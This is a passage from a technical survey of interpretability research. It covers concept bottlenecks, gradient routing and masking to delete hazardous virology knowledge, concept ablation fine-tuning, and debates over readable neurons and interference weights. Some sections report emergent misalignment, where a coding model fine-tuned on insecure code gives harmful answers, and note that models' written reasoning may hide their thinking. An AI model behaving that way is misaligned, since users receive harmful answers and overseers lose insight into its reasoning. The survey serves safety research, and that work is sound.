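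The last stage included four short phases in which the program added concept vectors and trained the model to respond to them. In a shorter trial, these phases raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but barely changed the concept score (1.21 to 1.24).

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason for caution about steering. He found a single vector that made an ordinary language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. In another experiment, two vectors each produced a different task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Contributions in Steerling-8B's output head add up exactly, but Hewitt's results suggest that the effects of adding vectors to earlier layers may not.

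A more practical test is whether people can use the concepts to correct the model's mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested this by replacing Steerling-8B's concept activations, and also tested other methods on an ordinary language model. It concludes that such methods cannot correct the models' errors. However, the paper describes all 33,732 named concepts as medical, although only about 8% of the concept library concerns medicine.

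### The company's case for faithfulness

Guide Labs does not claim to explain the whole network. It describes its explanations as a guarantee for specific questions, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". For such a guarantee, it sets five conditions:

1. The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept.
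3. Training has prepared the model for such changes.
4. The names accurately describe the concepts.
5. The concepts account for a stated share of the prediction.

The first two conditions hold by design for changes made just before the output head. In the "loan" example, removing "banking" lowers the score by 2.8, exactly the amount given in the explanation. A sparse autoencoder attached to a finished model does not guarantee this.

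Guide Labs also argues that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations easier to compare. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features. Two models trained with the same list at least share the same named concepts, though they may use those concepts differently.

The last two conditions depend on evidence. Guide Labs reports a score of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher activation than one without it, so chance would be 50%. But a concept can score well and still leak other information. The company gives the example of an activation for "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the activation, but the name "sports" would not fully describe what the activation represents.

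Guide Labs reports that interpretability improves as models grow. With more compute, the small models detected concepts better, separated named from discovered concepts more clearly and relied less on the residual. The named concepts' vectors also matched their names better. The fitted curves explained 50% to 73% of the variation between models. They predicted a concept contribution of 91.9% for Steerling-8B, somewhat above the actual 87.6%.

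All four measures concern the concept module, but the share of parameters outside it rises from about 11% in the smallest model to 96% in Steerling-8B. A larger model can therefore score better on every measure while doing far more computation that its concepts do not describe.

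## Letting people decide which parts learn what: gradient routing and concept ablation

A concept bottleneck lets people name the units of one layer. People can also decide which parts of a network learn from which data, or which information the network may use while it learns. Either choice expresses a prior, which is a preference for some trained networks over others that someone holds before seeing the data.

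### A penalty as a preference

A prior gives every possible model $M$ a probability $p(M)$. Bayes' rule combines it with how well the model explains the data $X$:

$$p(M \mid X) \propto p(X \mid M)\, p(M)$$

Maximising this product is the same as minimising $-\log p(X \mid M) - \log p(M)$. For a language model, the first term is the total prediction loss, so the second acts as a penalty. Suppose the prior makes large weights exponentially less likely, with $p(M) \propto e^{-\lambda \sum_i |w_i|}$. Then

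$$-\log p(M) = \lambda \sum_i |w_i| + \text{constant}$$

which is the L1 penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1 and the weights (0.6, 0.8) have a penalty of 1.4. The prior favours the first pair by a factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, so the second has to explain the data at least 1.5 times as well to be chosen.

Using an L1 penalty for interpretability means assuming that people find models with small or few weights easier to understand. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) mentions a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Lage and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the interpretability prior from people instead of assuming it.

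Their score measures how quickly people can work out a model's output for a given example. It equals a maximum time minus the average time people took. If the maximum is 60 seconds and people take 20 seconds on average for one example and 35 for another, the scores are 40 and 25. The average score over many examples gives $p(M)$, up to a constant.

Lage and colleagues first trained hundreds of decision trees that were accurate enough to be useful. Because each score requires a user study, they used a statistical model to estimate the scores of untested trees from those of similar ones, then used the estimates to choose the next tree to test. Over ten rounds with machine-learning researchers, response times fell. The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for data on edible and poisonous mushrooms, and one that had the fewest features for census data.

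So no single measure of simplicity predicted what people found easiest. But the human tests covered only two datasets and only decision trees, and the score measures speed rather than deeper understanding. A pilot study on Mechanical Turk failed because response times varied too much between workers. People also chose among models that were already trained, so their judgements did not affect how the models learned.

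### Choosing which weights an example may change

Gradient routing lets people intervene during training. In the method of Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, people label some of the data, and masks determine which parts of the network each label may update. The whole network still takes part in every prediction. During training, the program replaces an activation $a$ with

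$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals $a$, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient is multiplied by the mask $m$. A mask of 1 allows normal learning and a mask of 0 blocks it.

Suppose a model has two groups with one weight each, and its prediction for virology text is $w_1 + w_2$. The correct value is 4, the loss is the squared error, and both weights start at 0. The slope of the loss for each weight is 2 × (0 − 4) = −8, so one ordinary training step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 0.8. If training updates only group 1 on text labeled "virology", the weights become 0.8 and 0.

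Now suppose the second virology example has no label and updates both groups. The error is 3.2, so each weight rises by 0.64, to 1.44 in group 1 and 0.64 in group 2. If the remaining examples all have labels, only group 1 changes after that. The table shows the weights at the end of training.

| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 | Prediction | Prediction without group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
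| Every example labelled | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second example unlabelled | 3.36 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.64 |

If the unlabelled example comes after group 1 has reached 4, no error remains, so group 2 learns nothing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that once labelled data has trained a skill into one part of the network, that part also handles related unlabelled data, so other parts get little training signal for learning the skill.

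### Splitting an autoencoder in two

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on a small autoencoder that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and rebuilds the picture. Digits 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only through the other 16. The researchers also put an L1 penalty on all 32 numbers.

To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. The table gives its average error per pixel.

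| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and L1 penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| L1 penalty only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Only routing combined with the penalty split the digits cleanly. Digits are hard to separate because an encoding learned for some of them also works for the others. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 could encode 0 to 4 equally well. Routing controls which pictures each half learns from, but the penalty is needed to discourage each half from carrying information about the other half's digits. The researchers call this separation "unnatural" and say it needs heavy regularisation. Routing also split the representation in a classifier of 100 kinds of object, but accuracy fell considerably.

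A test on a language model with 303 million parameters came closer to the aim of readable units. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers let only one channel of the residual stream learn in the middle layers. That channel then promoted "California" most strongly, followed by related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words. Raising the channel's value made the model write about California.

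In principle, people could assign many concepts to channels this way, but Cloud and colleagues suspect that simple attempts would raise the training loss a lot. Routing also only determines where a network learns something, so a person who wants to know how the network uses the California channel still has to trace its connections.

### Removing a subject from a language model

If a skill sits in a known part of the network, people can delete it. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, about a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed the gradients from words typical of the tree and forest stories to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then trained the model briefly on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

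When some forest stories had no label, this removed more knowledge of forests than leaving out the labelled stories and training from scratch. The model also became worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. For the words most typical of forest stories, the original neurons had a mask of −0.75, so training pushed them away from predicting those words rather than only blocking learning. That could raise the loss on forest stories without confining the knowledge to the new neurons. Preliminary checks suggested that this was not the main cause, since the loss also rose on words that the researchers had not routed.

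In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the model evidently used them for much more than virology.

Brief retraining on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology examples, to test whether the knowledge would return easily, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text, or about 20% and 3% higher in perplexity. This shows some separation between the two, but only after retraining. These figures compare the model with itself before deletion, so they leave out any harm routing did to performance during the main training run.

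### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this damage. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights that an example may not change. The original method blocks gradients at activations, which also disturbs learning in earlier layers. In the new version, some text labelled "general" also passes through the network with the removable part switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. This changes the model's predictions for that text during training, which the original method does not do.

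They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared it with models trained without biology articles (weak filtering) or without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering). The table expresses each final loss as a compute penalty. A 5% penalty means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less compute.

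| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filtering | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The goal is a high penalty on biology. The negative penalties arise because the compute freed by filtering went to training on more general text. Masking reduces general knowledge only slightly, but it reduces knowledge of medicine and chemistry much more than weak filtering does. Some of that loss is unavoidable because these subjects overlap with biology.

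The small region also learned biology poorly. Even before deletion, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on the subject. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights reduced the penalty to 30%, but deletion then removed less of what the model had learned. Anyone who wants both a model that knows biology and one that doesn't therefore faces a trade-off.

The knowledge returned slowly with further training. The model needed 350 steps on a mixture that was half biology to match an ordinary model, the same number as after strict filtering. When researchers instead suppressed a model's biology knowledge after training, it needed only 50 steps.

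In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code their own small modules. Switching these modules on or off let one 800-million-parameter model approximate five models trained on differently filtered data. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering the training data at every size they tested.

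### Removing internal directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require people to label each example. People inspect directions in the model's activations and pick those that seem to represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the program removes these directions from the residual stream. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the stream $h$ with

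$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If $h$ is (2, 1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $h \cdot v$ is 2 and $h'$ is (0.8, −0.6). Since $h'$ has no component along $v$, the model can't lower its loss by relying on that direction.

In one test, a 32-billion-parameter coding model learns to write insecure code. Such models also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give these figures for two versions of the method. One takes its directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the other from a sparse autoencoder. Because the fine-tuning teaches the model to write insecure code, the task score is the share of code completions with a security flaw.

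| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The score before fine-tuning was 39.9%, so the two versions kept about 83% and 88% of the improvement. The version that removed more of the unwanted behaviour also learned the task less well.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that ablation removes too much, because the model may need the same direction for the task. Their method does not edit the activations and only stops fine-tuning from adding new reliance on a direction. They fine-tune the model normally and find the dominant direction of change in each weight matrix. They then start again and remove the part of each gradient that lies along that direction. This produced no harmful answers and a task score of 92.3%.

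The method also doesn't rely on people to find the unwanted concept in advance, but the dominant change has to be the unwanted one. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the unwanted concept produces a strong, consistent change, while the task's effects spread over many directions. If a simple task produces the dominant change instead, the method could block the task.

### When people choose wrongly or miss something

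Routing can also remove knowledge that people want to keep. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that unlabelled examples update the removable part too, so useful skills may end up there and be deleted with it. The California channel, for example, also picks up related words, which helps if the label was too narrow but hurts if someone wants to delete California and keep Texas.

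Missing labels cause the opposite problem, since unwanted knowledge can end up in the part of the model that is kept. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of then removing the Spanish. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After deletion, the model's Spanish ability matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

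Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English, and the missing labels were a random sample. Roland and colleagues also found that their method removed more than filtering did when half the labels were missing at random. They list non-random errors as an open question. For example, a person who labels only obvious virology will miss the same kinds of text every time.

Ward and colleagues fine-tuned language models using labels with such blind spots. Deleting the routed part often removed unwanted behaviour that the labels had missed, but the researchers warn that this fails if what the part learns from labelled cases doesn't carry over to unlabelled ones.

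It is also unclear whether absorption explains the successes. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests and call their evidence for absorption weak.

### Whether the network can rebuild what people block

A network can still store the same information along another direction when one is blocked. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues may have seen this when they blocked updates along a direction found from labelled answers. Harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two. They conclude that the model found new directions for the same behaviour, but the rise alone doesn't show which directions the model used.

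Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, followed this process in an image classifier. The network had to tell land birds from water birds, but in the training pictures every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land. The researchers found the direction that represents the background by comparing the same birds on both backgrounds, then penalised the network for basing its answer on that direction.

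When the penalised direction stayed fixed, the network moved the background information to a different direction. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps kept up with this change, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. Some penalties made the network stop using the background information while still representing it, and others removed it from the layer entirely.

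Information can also survive in a form that no single direction reveals. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for water, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for land. Both backgrounds have an average of (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two activations separates them. But two ReLU neurons in the next layer can recover the background:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1 - a_2) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{water} \\ 0 & \text{land} \end{cases}$$

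Fel and colleagues found something similar when they removed the difference between the average activations for land and water in a middle layer. They measured how often a detector ranked a water picture above a land one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. At that layer, a new linear detector, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, scored 59%, while a non-linear one scored over 98%. Linear detectors worked again two layers later.

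## Are constraints needed? Readable neurons in ordinary models

Accepting the drawbacks of sparsity makes sense only if ordinary networks are hard to read. Many researchers came to believe they are because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition explained why. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that these researchers misread the evidence, some of which he helped to produce. Nick Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and he calls his October 2026 essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, people can study an ordinary model's neurons directly.

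### Rereading an image classifier

The best-known early examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car detector in the network fed into a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons that later neurons could recover.

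Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads this pattern. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网, 2026), he now thinks the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including cars seen from the front. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, such as a fox's face or the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes have the opposite effect.

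The older tools contributed to the mistake. To see what a neuron detects, researchers had a program adjust an image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures show far more dogs than cars, so the adjusted images tended to fill up with dogs.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and Cammarata also blames the network's design for this. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other designers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Like sparse training, these changes affect how the network learns, but people already adopt them to improve performance.

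He explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history helps explain the neuron, but a person who sees it fire still has to work out which use applies. Because almost any two things can be linked by enough small steps, the idea also needs tests that could show it is wrong.

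In one such test, according to Leiphone, Cammarata retrained an early layer of InceptionV1 with 10 neurons instead of 480. Each neuron covered a broader group of related shapes, not the mix of unrelated shapes that superposition predicts for such a crowded layer. One neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence about curves, but early layers mostly handle simple shapes that have many similar variants, so a late layer would be a harder test.

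By contrast, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in the same network into more specific features. Cammarata found that the autoencoders' features responded more broadly than the network's own neurons.

### What counts as one job in a language model

Many recent language models use neurons that calculate two weighted sums of their inputs, $g$ and $u$. The activation is

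$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The first factor acts as a gate because it is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. If $g$ is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when $u$ is 2 and about −7.9 when $u$ is −2. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

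He estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2 to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied.

Better tools account for part of the difference. One tool classified a neuron for the *Titanic* as also having unrelated jobs, because it used only the preceding text and not the next word, which was often "boat". But Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% also depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he regards as one job. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two clean poles.

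Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support him in part. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. That figure leaves out neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

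Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether such neurons are useful. Without further training, selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Thinning out the neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present Goodfire's more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and perplexity would rise by about 6%.

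This is much like the top-k step in the Sparse Transformer, but applied to a model that was not trained for it. The result suggests that ordinary training already concentrates most of the useful signal in strong activations.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode was for "Colorado", but it also had a rare mode for "tornado".

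AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random passages with 95% accuracy. As with the Sparse Transformer's scores, this test is fairly easy because the comparison passages are random.

Predicting the strength of the activation at each token is harder. The researchers removed a neuron, put back strong activations predicted from its description, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this reversed. If removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would lower it by 0.008, a replacement that lowers it by 0.006 scores 75%. The descriptions scored 73%.

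The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, though other things may too. All these results are best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found ordinary neurons useful for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that circuits made from MLP neurons are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder latents.

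### How many neurons remain

A small share of a large model can still be a great many neurons. A team that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, thinned out 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The other dense families showed the same pattern:

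| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Sparse Transformer, a far smaller and weaker model, uses at most 40 neurons per token across its five layers.

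Goodfire's figure also left out the model's shared expert, a set of neurons that every token uses. With those neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. The team could reduce this to 12% at the same loss by ranking all the neurons together.

Routing may also explain some of the clean results. Neurons in experts seem selective partly because the router sends them only certain tokens. The team tested this on two models with experts by sorting the tokens into k-means clusters and ignoring the router's choices, and the neurons still looked almost as selective. The team has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

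These results show that an ordinary model's whole computation for one token involves too many neurons for a person to read, though the individual neurons may still be readable. The team plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### Which texts the neurons were tested on

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. People want to understand models partly to foresee bad behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. A description that works on ordinary text may add little there, and a person might predict the model's behaviour just as well by reading the prompt.

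The post proposes testing on harder material, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts designed to get round safety training. Weak activations are a particular concern because removing them raises the loss only slightly on average, but the damage could fall mostly on rare kinds of text. The same objection applies to the sparse models in earlier sections, which researchers tested mainly on children's stories and Python code.

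### Readable units with misleading connections

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, understanding the network also requires knowing how its neurons affect one another. Neurons affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer channels than the network has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts overlap in the stream because information must be compressed much more there than in the MLP neurons.

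A small example shows how overlap affects connections. Suppose units A, B and C should each promote only their own output, a, b or c, through a stream with two channels. A unit's effect on an output, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector the unit writes and the vector the output reads.

| Unit and what it writes | Output a reads (1, 0) | Output b reads (0, 1) | Output c reads (0.7, 0.7) |
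|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C: (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |

A has a strong connection to output c that serves no purpose. Connections like this, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, are called interference weights. With a third channel, all these weights could be zero.

In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers measured interference weights in a real but tiny language model (Turner, Wu and Batson, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 channels and 2.9 million parameters. They then replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, which are usually easier to interpret, and calculated the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

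In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The model still gives "E" a high score because several paths through the network each promote it to some extent, while the tokens they promote most strongly are wrong and differ from path to path.

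Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ lists what the weight adds to each token's score, $p$ gives the model's probabilities for those tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.001. The variance is about 0.004, so the effectiveness is 0.002. Another weight adds only 1, but to a token with a probability of 0.5. Its effectiveness is 0.125, about 60 times as high. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if it raises the scores of tokens that other paths have already made very unlikely.

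*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight, whose removal improves predictions. Helpfulness measures more directly whether the model benefits from a weight, but it takes a lot of compute to calculate.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness. Some large weights made sense, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to pieces of Chinese characters, but the largest weights from a feature for French word endings promoted Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, although moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. For "IN", ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", and pushed "utions" far down the list.

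Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so a better way of finding interference would still leave many weights. Turner and colleagues think progress depends on finding different units with fewer important connections between them.

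The study does not test Goodfire's claims directly, since it used transcoder features in a one-layer model. But neurons also pass information through a narrow residual stream, so their connections should have the same problem. Goodfire's method largely avoids it by tracing only the connections that matter on particular texts. The explanation therefore covers only those texts, and a connection that other paths normally outweigh might still matter on an unusual prompt. An earlier toy-model note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that people's ability to analyse a whole network at all may depend on whether they can ignore interference weights.

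### What this would mean for sparse training

If Goodfire is right, better tools could achieve most of the readability gains from limiting how many neurons fire, and do so more easily. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse neurons scored well above their dense ones, but the models were tiny and a small language model wrote the neuron descriptions. Applying Goodfire's tests to the same models would show how much of the gap remains. Concept bottlenecks and gradient routing would keep some of their value either way, because they let people correct a concept or delete a subject from the model.

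Goodfire may be right about neurons, but the connections between them may still be hard to read. This best fits the evidence so far, including the finding that single weights are easier to describe in sparse models than in dense ones. If so, limits on connections would be more useful than limits on activations. Suppose one neuron writes to four of 2,048 channels and another reads from four, all chosen at random. They share a channel less than 1% of the time, so nearly all such pairs have a virtual weight of exactly zero, whereas nearly every pair in a dense model has a non-zero one.

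If Goodfire is wrong, and the descriptions fail on unusual text or weak activations turn out to matter, the original case for constraints stands.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It explained that progress had been disappointing, most methods worked poorly on the behaviour of current models, and inherently interpretable models showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to use for the most capable systems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also turned to work with nearer-term uses, because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models and expects models' written reasoning to reveal less of their thinking.
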